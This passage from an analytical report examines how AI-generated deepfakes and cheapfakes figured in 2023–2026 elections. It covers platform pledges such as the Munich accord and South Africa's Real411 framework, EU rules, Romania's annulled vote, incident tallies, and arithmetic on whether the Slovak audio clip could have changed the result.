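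The accord's commitments ran only through 2024 and did not cover AI-written text, nor models meant for research or mainly for business customers. The accord mentioned cheapfakes as a similar danger but made no specific commitment on them. The promises to detect and respond applied only to content intended for public distribution, which excludes private messages. TribLive pointed out that the companies had not committed to banning or removing deepfakes, and suggested that this vagueness had helped persuade so many of them to sign. No electoral authority was a party to the accord, so none gained a right to have its reports answered.

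Three months after the signing, policymakers and researchers warned that they had not seen enough concrete action, according to CyberScoop. A year after the signing, the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, published the fullest review, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It examined three occasions on which companies could report what they had done: a written request from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update for the accord's website that September, and the centre's own questions in December.

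Warner got some information from 85% of the companies, but fewer than half responded on either of the other two occasions. On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments. ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok responded all three times.

The answers varied in quality as well as quantity. Google gave Warner details of its election information panels and of a €25 million contribution to a fund for fact-checkers. X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but it did not describe anything they did. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership of an industry body as evidence of cooperation.

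These results measure how well companies reported their work more than what they did. The Brennan Center accepted the companies' claims as true, so a company with a poor record could score well if it sent a detailed letter, and one that had worked hard could score badly if it wrote little. The accord had set no common measures and allowed no outside audit, so the centre often could not check the claims. It recommended that signatories to any later accord pay into a common fund for independent auditors.

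### Real411 and the missing platform

South Africa's Electoral Commission (IEC) had been working with platforms for longer than most electoral authorities. In 2019, the IEC and Media Monitoring Africa launched Real411, a website where anyone can report election falsehoods, hate speech, incitement or harassment of journalists. In October 2021, ahead of municipal elections, the IEC announced an agreement with Google, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok (Electoral Commission, 2021).

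The commission signed a more formal framework with Google, Meta and TikTok in July 2023, ahead of the national election of 29 May 2024. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk and soon to be renamed X, was invited but did not join. X signed the Munich accord seven months later, but the accord gave South African officials no channel for getting a post reviewed.

Media Monitoring Africa's *Tracking Trends from Real411* (2024) describes how Real411 handled complaints. Three reviewers with expertise in media, technology and law assessed the post and gave their reasons, and a senior member of staff then made the final decision. Even if a post met the definition of disinformation, reviewers could decide that the public interest favoured leaving it up. Real411 published each outcome with reasons, and anyone aggrieved by it could appeal to a panel chaired by a retired Constitutional Court judge. The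 decisions were not binding, but Media Monitoring Africa could escalate a post to a platform, and Meta gave it and the commission a "trusted flagger" profile for this purpose.

The commission stayed largely in the background, partly because the Supreme Court of Appeal held in 2021 that it could not rule on alleged breaches of the electoral code or impose penalties. It could only try to conciliate or refer the matter to a court. During the 2024 campaign the commission could see the complaints, but the reviewers and Media Monitoring Africa's staff assessed them. This meant the commission did not have to rule on disputes between parties, which Britain's commission also wants to avoid. But the work depended on reviewers who mostly volunteered their time and on the money the non-profit could raise.

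DFRLab's *Lessons learned from South Africa's 2024 elections* (2024) reports that Real411 received 286 election-related complaints in 2024 (it also gives the total as 289), compared with 99 for the 2019 national election and 50 for the 2021 municipal elections. The "roughly six-fold increase" it quotes fits a comparison with 2021; complaints nearly tripled from 2019. Reviewers upheld 53% of the complaints about false information that they had finished assessing.

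X accounted for 68% of the complaints about false information. The companies that had signed the framework accounted for about 30%: TikTok for 15%, WhatsApp for 8%, Facebook for 6% and YouTube for 1%. Because WhatsApp's messages are encrypted, the framework offered a practical way to deal with only about a fifth of the complaints. These shares depend on who chose to complain, and strangers can see posts on X more easily than messages in a family's WhatsApp group.

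### A fake Trump and a fake Biden

Few of the falsehoods involved AI. Voters reported claims that the pens at polling stations contained disappearing ink, and that people wearing false nails could not vote. According to a rumour dating back to at least 2011, the votes of people who stayed at home went to the governing African National Congress (ANC). DFRLab, a research group that investigates online manipulation, found that synthetic media played a limited role compared with such claims.

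The best-known deepfake showed Donald Trump urging South Africans to vote for the uMkhonto weSizwe (MK) party, led by former president Jacob Zuma. According to CIPESA's *Disinformation and Electoral Integrity in South Africa's 2024 Polls*, the 30-second video appeared in March 2024, and AFP identified it as an altered 2017 television interview. Zuma's daughter Duduzile Zuma-Sambudla shared it on X with laughing emojis, and her post got more than 150,000 views. Other users replied with their own Trump fakes, one endorsing the Inkatha Freedom Party and another the Economic Freedom Fighters.

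A deepfake video showed Joe Biden threatening to impose sanctions on South Africa and declare it an enemy state if the ANC won. The video first appeared on TikTok and eventually disappeared from there, but it resurfaced on Facebook and X, and a member of the public sent a copy from WhatsApp to the fact-checkers at Africa Check. At least one X user who shared it identified it as a deepfake. Separate agreements with each platform do little about copies that move between them, and one of these platforms had no agreement.

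### What the platforms did with complaints

Bird told Hussain (2024) that Meta and TikTok had acted on posts reported to them, while "X has done nothing". X did put a "manipulated media" label on the Trump fake, so it sometimes applied its own rules even though it would not make commitments to the commission. In its final report a month later, Bird's organisation was more guarded about the companies that had signed, saying it had "little information" on what they had done with the complaints it escalated, or how quickly. Bird may well have seen some posts disappear, but without a record nobody can say what proportion did, or whether they did so before the vote.

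The platforms did worse in a test of how they approve advertisements. Lawyers at South Africa's Legal Resources Centre submitted 16 advertisements containing election disinformation to YouTube and TikTok, scheduled them for a later date and deleted them before anyone could see them. *Framework Agreement*, by Dass, Hendricks and Robertson, reports that each platform rejected only one. The test did not cover the handling of complaints, so it does not show that the companies ignored Real411. But both had promised to keep such material off their platforms, and the approval process gave them a chance to stop it before publication.

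Media Monitoring Africa, since renamed Moxii Africa, recommended a special electoral code on online falsehoods, and the commission issued one on 4 September 2026, ahead of that November's municipal elections. According to SAnews' *IEC enters into partnership to counter disinformation* (2026), the code binds parties, candidates and anyone acting for them, and carries the same sanctions as the general electoral code. The platforms remain under a voluntary agreement, which Google, Meta and TikTok renewed in October 2026. Microsoft also joined, but X again did not.

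The available complaint figures for 2026 are hard to reconcile. Patel (2026) reported on 20 October under the headline *IEC receives over 700 election misinformation complaints, enlists Google, Meta and TikTok*. The day after the vote, ITWeb's *IEC tool flags misinformation spread on socials* (2026) reported 34 complaints on Real411, with X accounting for 58.8%. The smaller figure may cover only a few days. The commission's chief electoral officer, Sy Mamabolo, said the partnership enables "instantaneous remedial action", but neither report gives response times.

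### Europe's guidelines and the parties' promise

The European Union held elections to its parliament from 6 to 9 June 2024. Its Digital Services Act, fully in force since that February, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their services pose to elections. A company that fails to do so can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The European Commission, which supervises these companies, issued guidelines in the spring on how they could meet this duty. *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024) summarises the sections on AI. Services that generate content should make it detectable, for instance with watermarks, and have testers try to misuse their tools before an election. Platforms that only distribute content should label deepfakes clearly, with labels that survive resharing. The guidelines were not binding,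 but a platform that ignored them would still have to show that it was reducing the risks another way.

On 24 April the Commission held what it called a stress test, in which platforms, national regulators and civil society groups worked through invented cases of election manipulation. Such an exercise can reveal that participants do not know whom to contact. The Commission did not publish how each company performed, so voters learned only that the test had taken place.

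European political parties also signed a code of conduct on 9 April. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, drew it up in collaboration with the Commission. Among other things, the parties promised to label content they had made with AI.

Researchers soon found unlabelled images. AI Forensics counted 51 cases of AI-generated imagery on large platforms in France during May and June, most of them linked to two far-right parties, National Rally and Reconquest. Some may have been part of the campaign for the early French parliamentary election, called on 9 June, rather than the European one. In Italy, Alliance4Europe identified 19 posts by Lega and its leader, Matteo Salvini. The first contrasted a pregnant Jesus, representing Europe, with a happy traditional family, representing Italy. Neither Lega nor the platforms labelled any of the 19. DFRLab had earlier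 examined dozens of posts by parties in the same far-right European alliance and found a label on only one.

Few viewers are likely to have mistaken the pregnant Jesus for a photograph, but some images from the Alternative for Germany were more misleading. Its regional branches published pictures of young people who did not exist, with their supposed reasons for joining the party, such as there being too many wind turbines. As with the invented Reform voters in Britain, there was no real person who could complain about being depicted.

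Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón found no widespread use of synthetic media in the campaign, but warn that nobody can determine its exact extent, since even the platforms struggle to detect it. They accept that difficulty but argue that platforms could at least label what politicians and parties post. Their argument is convincing because the official accounts are known and few enough for a person to check. One account supporting National Rally even labelled the long version of its song as AI-generated, but not the short one.

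The European federations to which national parties belong signed the code, so a national party could argue that it had not signed. That is a weak defence for a party whose federation had signed, but it shows how a promise can lose force between the organisation that makes it and the staff who post the pictures. The code set no fine or other legal penalty for breaches.

### The annulled vote in Romania

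Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put in single figures, came first with about 23% of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. On 2 December the Constitutional Court confirmed the result, which sent him into a run-off on 8 December against Elena Lasconi, a centre-right mayor.

Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified documents from the intelligence services. They described a network of about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote, and influencers who had been paid to promote Georgescu but had not marked their videos as political advertising. One TikTok user had paid $381,000 to people promoting the candidate. The services considered the operation typical of a state actor and pointed towards Russia, but the documents did not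 prove that Russia had run it.

On 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the run-off, the court annulled the whole election. It relied on the declassified documents and held that the campaign had distorted voters' choice and undermined the equality of the candidates. Its main grounds were undeclared funding and the opaque use of digital technology and AI in breach of electoral law. The court mentioned AI but did not identify a deepfake or explain what the AI had done. Georgescu's supporters had mostly watched genuine footage of him, and the evidence concerned accounts, payments and how TikTok's recommendation system had spread the videos.

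Rules on synthetic media would therefore have made little difference. Most of the videos were not made with AI, and voters needed a label saying that somebody had paid for them. Calabrese and Müller make a similar point in *The Election Year 2024 and Tech Policy Around the World* (2025), where they see the annulment as evidence of poor transparency about campaign money, weak efforts by platforms to assess and reduce risks in individual countries, and vulnerable recommendation systems.

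The ruling remains contested. The court had confirmed the first round four days before annulling it, and most of the new evidence came from intelligence services whose sources the public could not examine. In January 2025 the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned against annulling elections on classified intelligence alone. The best defence of the court is that it had two days left and an illegitimate president would have been much harder to remove. Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, won the new election in May 2025, from which the authorities had barred Georgescu.

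The European Commission had legal powers over platforms that no party to the Munich accord or South Africa's framework had. On 5 December 2024 it ordered TikTok to preserve data relevant to elections in the EU. On 17 December it opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act into whether TikTok had adequately reduced the risks from coordinated manipulation of its recommendations and from its handling of political advertising and paid political content. The case did not depend on deepfakes. It came after the election, so its value lay in making TikTok and other platforms prepare better for the next one.

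Enforcement also depends on national regulators, which supervise platforms alongside the Commission. Calabrese and Müller report that in May 2025 the Commission took Czechia, Spain, Cyprus, Poland and Portugal to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to appoint these regulators properly or give them the necessary powers.

### Promises outsiders can check

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and rely instead on notes written by users. The same month Google told the European Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. Neither step broke the Munich accord, which had expired. Ending fact-checking in South Africa would not necessarily break the framework there either, because the companies promised only to act under their own policies, which they can change at any time. Before the 2024 election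 Meta had advertised its work with Africa Check and AFP, whose verdicts triggered warning labels, but working with them was Meta's own decision. Keeping a fact-checking partner does not guarantee action either, as Meta's refusals before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025 showed.

| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Munich: seek to detect deceptive AI content | Nothing, without data from the companies | Companies' own accounts, often vague |
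| Munich: inform the public about their work | Whether companies published anything | Fewer than half sent an update to the accord's website |
| South Africa: give priority to the commission's reports | Whether a post is still up, if someone keeps a record | Little information on action or speed |
| European party code: label AI-generated content | Every public post by a party | Far-right parties rarely used labels |
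| Digital Services Act: reduce risks to elections | Little directly, but the Commission can demand data | Formal proceedings against TikTok |

Researchers checking labels counted only the images they recognised as AI-generated, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. But they could count without anyone's permission and publish before anyone had agreed on a definition of success. A promise of "seeking to detect" could not be checked even if the company were honest, because nobody had specified how much searching was enough.

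South Africa's commission could make its agreement much easier to check, without asking the platforms for anything, if it or Moxii Africa recorded when each report went to a company and looked at the post again after an hour, a day and a week. South Korea's commission already keeps data on how long platforms take to delete posts. Comparable figures for South Africa would show whether X is slower than the companies that signed.

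## How much synthetic media circulated in 2024

Nobody knows how much synthetic media circulated in the 2024 election campaigns, because the platforms that could have counted it published very little. Researchers and journalists tallied reported incidents, but their tallies do not measure how many people saw each one. The fullest worldwide tally for the year's national elections contains 215 incidents. Most comparisons found far more cheapfakes than synthetic media, though the ratio depends heavily on what the researchers compared.

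### The main tallies

The International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Switzerland, compiled the list of 215 incidents. According to its report *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025), the list covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, and 80% of those countries had at least one incident. An incident is any reported political use of generative AI, including voter targeting, but 90% involved making content such as audio messages, images or videos. The source was unknown in 46% of incidents. Candidates and parties were responsible for 25%, foreign actors for 20% and others for 9%.

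The panel classed 69% of the incidents as harmful. It worked from news reports, and the IPIE (2025) press release describes these incidents as "portrayed as having a harmful role", so the figure reflects how the coverage presented them, not measured damage. CIVICUS wrongly calls all 215 incidents deepfake disinformation, although its own summary of the panel's data includes uses that the panel judged beneficial.

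The 78 cases that Kapoor and Narayanan analysed came from WIRED's AI Elections Project. WIRED's method note, *AI Election Project Methodology and Submission Information*, limits the list to examples found "in the wild" where journalists were highly certain that generative AI was involved, and calls it "almost certainly an undercount". Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan found that one entry was a video of a hired actor. Four were financial scams that used politicians' faces. Of the 74 cases that were not scams, 39 involved no intent to deceive.

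The German Marshall Fund, an American policy organisation, started its list of deepfakes on 1 September 2023 to include Slovakia's election. According to the Fund's *Spitting Images*, a deepfake qualifies only if it has had international press coverage or a fact-check, and several deepfakes that tell the same story at about the same time count as one entry. The list had 133 entries when Kapoor and Narayanan consulted it. It still had fewer than 200 when *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025) compared eight such trackers for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit.

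In May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, reported AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections held since January 2023, according to TechInformed. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) gives their counts of confirmed viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes that summer, which were 16 in the British general election and 11 in the European and French elections combined. They later found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the American presidential campaign, as quoted in *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin.

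| Tally | What one entry is | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPIE | A reported political use of generative AI | 2024 | 215 |
| WIRED, analysed by Kapoor and Narayanan | A use of generative AI found in public | 2024 | 78 |
| German Marshall Fund | A deepfake, or a group of them with one story | From September 2023 | 133, later more |
| Turing Institute, May 2024 | A national election with AI interference | From January 2023 | 19 of 112 |
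| Turing Institute, summer 2024 | A confirmed case that went viral | June and July 2024 | 16 in Britain, 11 in the EU and France |

Linzer and colleagues describe two much longer lists. Purdue University's list had over 700 records, but they included cheapfakes, political events outside elections and genuine material that somebody had called fake. The Abundance Institute's list had more than 46,500 records, each a news article about AI and the American election.

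### Why nobody can add or rank the tallies

Adding these figures would count the same events several times, since a case as famous as the Biden robocall belongs on most of the lists. Gulbrandsen, Just and Peters (2026) combined two trackers in *The good, the bad, and the obscure*, but used them to sort uses of synthetic media into types, such as defaming, spoofing and informing.

The IPIE found incidents in 80% of the countries it studied, and the Turing researchers found interference in 17% of the elections they studied, but the two figures are not directly comparable. A candidate who openly translated a speech with AI would count towards the IPIE figure but not the Turing one. The Turing count also ended before Britain, the European Union and the United States had voted.

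Incident counts are also an unreliable way to rank countries. India and the United States top the IPIE's list with 30 incidents each, and only eight countries reached double figures. Both have huge electorates, but they also get a great deal of news coverage. *AI/Democracy Initiative*, from the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP), describes a search of the news in six countries. The search returned the most articles for the United States and the fewest for South Africa, which also had the most and fewest incidents, respectively. Americans may have used more AI, but the same result would appear if recorded incidents simply rose with coverage. The council acknowledges that its list favours larger, more publicised events.

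A list of incidents based on news reports can miss synthetic media. Belgium is among the countries with the fewest incidents in the IPIE's news-based data, and some of those countries had only one. For *Visual Misinformation and Election Campaigns* (Anstead and Cammaerts, 2025), research assistants set up dummy accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X, followed prominent left-wing or right-wing users, and checked the feeds every day for about six weeks. In Belgium they collected 24 pieces of visual misinformation, of which 38%, about nine, were AI-generated. Posts can't be compared directly with incidents, but few journalists would write a story about any one of these posts.

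Tallies drawn from the news also cover small languages, local races and private messages poorly. The German Marshall Fund relies mainly on English-language media. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reported that the publication Rest of World started its own tracker partly because newsrooms were likely to concentrate on Britain, the United States and the EU. Sam Stockwell, who led much of the Turing research, told a parliamentary committee in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that fewer fact-checkers watch local contests and that voters in them may be more open-minded about the candidates. In Mexico, which elected over 20,000 officials on one day, Linzer and colleagues found that AI-generated images and audio affected candidates mainly in local elections. Mexicans also use WhatsApp heavily, and nobody can search its private chats for fakes.

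Mistakes in identifying AI content can make a count too high or too low. Linzer and colleagues report that free image detectors are unreliable and sometimes contradict one another, and audio can be even harder to judge. Because a British parliamentary candidate's profile picture looked AI-edited, people wrongly claimed he did not exist, and he received online abuse. Some Americans also claimed that Biden's televised withdrawal from the presidential race was fake.

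Officials who search for posts themselves do not depend on journalists to find them, but they count more posts when more people search, as happened in South Korea in 2025.

None of these tallies measures views, so a deepfake of Keir Starmer with 1.5 million views and one with a few thousand would each be a single entry. DFRLab scored the online engagement of foreign interference cases in the 2020 American election, but had to drop that score in 2024 because Meta had shut down its CrowdTangle tool and other platforms had restricted their data. Surveys can partly fill the gap. In one Indonesian survey, 23% of voters recalled the fake scolding of Anies Baswedan. According to PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024), which summarises a Financial Times report, only one in 20 Britons in another study recognised any of the most shared political items.

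News coverage can also enlarge the audience for a fake. The Turing researchers traced the spread of a deepfake that showed a Secret Service agent smirking during the assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Three of the ten most influential accounts that spread it belonged to American news providers and one to a fact-checking organisation, and all four had clearly described it as a deepfake. So the press coverage that gets a fake onto most lists may also be the reason many people saw it.

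### Compared with cheapfakes and plain lies

Kapoor and Narayanan cite three comparisons in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI-generated content. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the 2024 American election, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content. An Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheapfakes and conventionally edited items as deepfakes. In Bangladesh, cheapfakes were more than 20 times as common. These ratios may be somewhat too high, because a fact-checker can often expose a recycled photograph by finding the original, whereas a good voice clone may go unrecognised.

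Other sources measured AI's share of false or disputed content, and their results range from under 1% to almost half. Brookings' *The impact of generative AI in a global election year*, written before most of the year's elections, counted how many claims rated false by PolitiFact, and how many corrections proposed by X users for misleading posts, mentioned AI.

| Source | Material examined | AI's share |
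|---|---|---|
| Meta | All misinformation rated by its fact-checking partners during major 2024 elections | Under 1% |
| Brookings | More than 300,000 corrections proposed by X users | Just over 1% |
| Brookings | About 1,300 claims that PolitiFact rated false | 6% |
| News Literacy Project | Cheapfakes and AI content about the American election | About 12% |
| Anstead and Cammaerts | Visual misinformation in dummy accounts' feeds in four countries | 49% |

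Meta's figure is the most quoted and probably the least informative. *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024’s Global Elections* (2024) compares AI content about elections, politics and social topics with all fact-checked misinformation. If that total includes false posts on subjects such as health or celebrities, as the wording suggests, AI's share of political misinformation was higher. Outside fact-checkers made the ratings, according to Axios' *Elections dodge deepfake threat* (2024), so the figure also leaves out anything they did not examine. Meta did not publish the number of items or how often they were viewed.

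Meta also reported refusing 590,000 requests to its image generator for pictures of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance or Tim Walz in the month before the American election, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*. The requests are a sign of demand for such images, but many may have been jokes, and anyone Meta refused could have tried another company's tool.

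The 49% that Anstead and Cammaerts found is high partly because they collected only visual material, which excludes false claims typed in posts or spoken in interviews, and because they included satire and mockery. Satire and mockery made up 39% of their 402 items, so much of this "misinformation" was not meant to fool anyone. They coded only 25% of the items as credible. In Britain, 49% of items were doctored without AI, and 41% used AI.

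One study found AI-generated items less plausible than other fakes on average, but in the United States it coded 69.1% of AI-generated items as credible, compared with 16.3% of the rest. These percentages are hard to reconcile with the study's overall figure of 37% for American items. AI had generated 60% of those items, so about 48% of the total should have been coded as credible. AI-generated items may still have been more credible than other fakes in the United States, but the size of the difference is doubtful.

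Foreign governments' propagandists also made fakes with and without AI. The Washington Times (2024) reported in September that Microsoft's analysts had logged "hundreds of instances" of Russia, Iran and China using AI over 14 months. DFRLab's public tracker of foreign interference in the American election listed generative AI as a method in 39 of 90 cases. Using AI did not guarantee an audience. Microsoft's *Russian US election interference targets support for Ukraine after slow start* found that people were more likely to share simple forgeries, such as a false story under a real news agency's logo. Microsoft sells AI products and might prefer reassuring findings, but the Atlantic Council (2024), DFRLab's parent organisation, similarly observed in October that few deepfakes had had the impact people feared and that audiences treated most of them like memes.

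Politicians' own false statements are harder to count alongside fakes, because one sentence in a speech can reappear in thousands of posts. In his evidence, Stockwell ranks false statements by politicians and influencers above AI as a source of misleading content, but he gives no ratio. The best-known American examples fit his ranking. Trump claimed in a televised debate that Haitian immigrants were eating people's pets. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of that story or of the falsehoods about government relief after two hurricanes.

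### Whom the fakes targeted

Smears of candidates were the most common type of AI-enabled misinformation the Turing researchers found in the American campaign. One deepfake showed Harris making derogatory comments about Trump. Other fakes invented endorsements, such as the images Trump circulated suggesting that Taylor Swift supported him. Some targeted candidates for local and other lower offices, whom few national reporters were following.

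Many of the images were about groups of voters rather than politicians, so a rule that protects only candidates would not cover them. Anstead and Cammaerts found that hostility to migrants or Muslims accounted for 12% of the themes they coded, and 37% in Belgium. During Britain's campaign, networks linked to the Russian government posted xenophobic AI-generated images on Facebook pages.

Sexual deepfakes mostly targeted women. A Channel 4 News investigation in July 2024 found that several leading British politicians were victims of deepfake pornography, and Stockwell reports that many of them felt distressed and "sick". In Bangladesh, deepfakes showed the opposition politician Rumin Farhana in a bikini and her colleague Nipun Ray in a swimming pool, according to the Wikipedia article *Artificial intelligence and elections*. The images were not explicit, but they could embarrass a politician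 in a conservative society. International IDEA's *Artificial Intelligence and Information Integrity*, which examined the 2024 elections in Brazil and Mexico, found that such abuse disproportionately targeted women and LGBTQIA+ candidates.

Sexual deepfakes are almost certainly undercounted. A woman who says publicly that she is a victim will lead some people to search for the images, so she has good reason to keep quiet. The German Marshall Fund lists only cases that already have credible coverage, and it does not link to the images or to sources that do. This policy protects victims but leaves out those who stayed silent.

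Such images can do harm even if nobody believes they are real. Stockwell warns that they could make women less willing to stand for election. This fear is reasonable, but the effect has not yet been measured. Measuring it would require records of women who considered standing and decided against it. Altay and Mercier, whom CIVICUS quotes, have long argued that the alarm over AI in elections was exaggerated, and they worry that this alarm distracts from the harassment of women and minorities.

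### Harmless and helpful uses

Kapoor and Narayanan judged half of their cases non-deceptive. Campaigning was the most common use among these, and in 19 of the 22 campaigning cases the aim was apparently to improve campaign material. Other uses informed the public. Journalists in Venezuela presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government retribution, and the Arizona Agenda, a local news organisation, made deepfakes to show readers how easily anyone could make them.

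The IPIE judged 38% of the incidents involving national parties and candidates to be beneficial, and 16% focused on civic outreach or accessibility. Parties and candidates were responsible for about a quarter of the 215 incidents, so it judged roughly 20 of theirs to be beneficial.

News reports probably understate the share of harmless uses. Researchers at New York University told Linzer and colleagues that the press had already reported most of the bad uses they found, while their own searches mainly turned up bland, non-deceptive ones. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond disinformation and deepfakes*, another survey of news reports, also warns that its method probably missed some behind-the-scenes uses. American campaigns used AI to analyse data and draft scripts for canvassers, and neither use was visible to the public.

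Anstead and Cammaerts argue that a racist image can do harm even if nobody mistakes it for a photograph, because it can help extremists recognise one another and form networks. Their evidence shows that such images circulated, but not that they helped extremists form networks.

### The thinner record after 2024

CIVICUS reports that comprehensive data on deepfake disinformation in the 2025 elections are not available because news coverage fell. More than 100 national elections were due that year, according to Stockwell's *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (2025), so a shorter list of incidents would not have shown that fakes were becoming rarer. Stockwell found more sophisticated disinformation than in 2024, as well as attempts to reduce turnout and to feed false information to chatbots. Incident lists are poorly suited to recording false chatbot answers, because each user gets a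 private answer that nobody else can check.

Existing studies cover single countries, such as the one on Canada's 2025 election. Researchers found relatively little AI content before the Dutch election in October 2025, but some deepfake posts drew 23 times the engagement of standard political content, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory (2026). Those posts are a poor guide to the typical deepfake, but they fit the Canadian finding that the danger came from a small number of fakes. Britain's pilot in 2026 found only ten seriously misleading deepfakes in about three million posts, while South Korea's officials requested more than 10,000 deletions. The two countries' search methods and definitions differed so much that these figures are almost useless for judging which country had more fakes.

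The headline of an April 2026 article in The American Prospect, *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes*, suggested that deepfakes had become more common in the United States since 2024. Campaigns had become bolder, as the Republican deepfake of Chuck Schumer showed, and the tools had improved. Measuring the growth in volume would require counting by the same rules in both years, which some sources can no longer do. Meta's under-1% figure depended on ratings from its fact-checking partners. The company has since ended that programme in the United States, so it cannot produce a comparable American figure for the 2026 midterms.

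## Whether synthetic media changed votes or turnout

Whether a fake changed an election depends on how many people saw or heard it (R), what share of them voted differently because of it (s), and the winner's margin in votes (M). Even a complete count of fakes could not show this. Each person who switches from one candidate to the other moves the gap between them by two votes, because one candidate loses a vote and the other gains one, so a fake reverses the result only if 2sR is greater than M. If the fake instead keeps people at home, each of them moves the gap by one vote, and sR must be greater than M.

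In a race won by 10,000 votes, a fake attacking the winner and seen by 100,000 people would change the result only if it led more than 5% of them to switch to the runner-up, or more than 10% to stay home. These percentages are net, because the attack may also lead some viewers to support the candidate. They are also shares of all viewers, including people who would never have voted for the candidate.

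### The arithmetic of the Slovak clip

In Slovakia's 2023 election, Robert Fico's Smer party won 681,017 votes and Michal Šimečka's Progressive Slovakia won 533,136, a margin of 147,881 (Štátna komisia pre voľby, *Zápisnica o výsledku volieb do Národnej rady Slovenskej republiky*, 2023). AFP's fact-checker counted at least 130,000 views of the vote-buying clip on Facebook and Instagram. If 130,000 different people saw it, more than 56.9% of them would have had to switch from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of the clip for it to have changed which party finished ahead.

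To change which party finished first, the clip would have had to move more than half of the 130,000 people who heard it from Progressive Slovakia to Smer. It could not have done so by keeping Šimečka's supporters at home. Even if all 130,000 had been his supporters and the clip had kept every one of them from voting, his party would still have finished almost 18,000 votes behind Smer without the clip.

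The 56.9% figure understates the obstacle, because most Slovaks did not vote for Progressive Slovakia, which won 18% of the vote. If a fifth of the audience had supported the party and all of them had switched to Smer, the gap would have moved by 52,000 votes, about a third of the margin. Supporters probably made up less than a fifth of the audience, since the clip spread mostly through the accounts of pro-Russian public figures.

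But the figure of 130,000 excludes Telegram, closed groups and chain emails. The Times (2023) suggested that hundreds of thousands of people might have heard it. The calculation is easy to repeat for larger audiences.

| People who heard the clip | Share who must switch to Smer | Share of Progressive Slovakia supporters who must switch, if they were a fifth of the audience |
|---|---|---|
| 130,000 | 56.9% | Impossible |
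| 300,000 | 24.6% | Impossible |
| 500,000 | 14.8% | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.4% | 37% |
| 3,007,123 (everyone who voted) | 2.5% | 12% |

Even if the clip had reached a million people, almost eight times the audience AFP measured, more than a third of the party's supporters among them would have had to switch to its main opponent to change the result. They would have had to do so within two days, after their own candidate had called the clip nonsense. That is very unlikely, but a smaller effect is possible whatever the size of the audience.

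A better objection to the calculation is that the largest party does not necessarily form the government. *Parliamentary election in Slovakia, 30 September 2023* (Gyárfášova, 2024) explains that Smer governed with two partners, Hlas and the Slovak National Party (SNS), and that the three held 79 of the 150 seats. SNS had cleared the 5% threshold for entering parliament by only about 18,600 votes. If it had missed the threshold, the seat formula would have given Smer and Hlas 73 seats, three short of a majority, and Fico would have needed another partner.

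So the margin that mattered for who governed was about an eighth of the margin between the two leading parties. If the clip brought SNS 18,600 votes from other parties, it may have changed the government. That is 14% of the measured audience, far less than 57% but still a lot for one recording. About one SNS voter in nine would have chosen the party because of the clip. No evidence shows that this happened. A late shift of a few thousand votes could also have hurt or helped Fico's side elsewhere, since the far-right party Republika missed the threshold by about 7,300 votes.

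### The dispute over the Slovak result

The claim that the clip decided the election appeared mostly in headlines. The Dial wrote in its subtitle that an altered video "swung" the vote, but the article concludes that nobody can gauge its influence. The Times asked in its headline whether this was the first election swung by deepfakes, then reported that the effect was unclear.

The claim was plausible because many voters decided late and the result contradicted two exit polls. According to The Dial, 30% of voters were still undecided a week before the clip began to circulate. The Slovak Spectator reported that an exit poll by the agency Focus put Progressive Slovakia ahead of Smer by 23.5% to 21.9%. A second exit poll also had Progressive Slovakia winning, but the count put Smer first by 22.9% to 18%.

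The gap between the exit polls and the count cannot show that the clip changed votes. Exit pollsters ask people how they have just voted, and the clip had been circulating for two days by then, so any votes it changed would already have been in the answers. The gap must have come from something else, most obviously from who agreed to answer.

In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik argue that distrustful Fico supporters avoided pollsters, which made him look weaker than he was. Dohnal (2023), in *Polls by Focus, Ako, NMS and Ipsos were relatively accurate*, summarises a newspaper analysis that agrees. It found that the pre-election polls were fairly close, that the exit polls were much worse, and that every agency had underestimated Smer. But refusals by Smer's voters cannot be the whole explanation. Focus had Smer only one point too low but Progressive Slovakia five and a half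 points too high, so Šimečka's supporters were probably also more willing than most people to answer.

The polls taken before the clip appeared are a fairer test. They also had Smer too low, which leaves room for a late swing, but there is a simpler explanation for such a swing than the clip. OSW, a Polish research institute, reported that Fico won over potential Republika voters at the end of the campaign by presenting the election as a choice between Smer and Progressive Slovakia. Recent polls had shown Republika entering parliament. Votes that moved from Republika to Smer would not have reduced Šimečka's total, whereas the clip theory holds only if large numbers of his own supporters left him.

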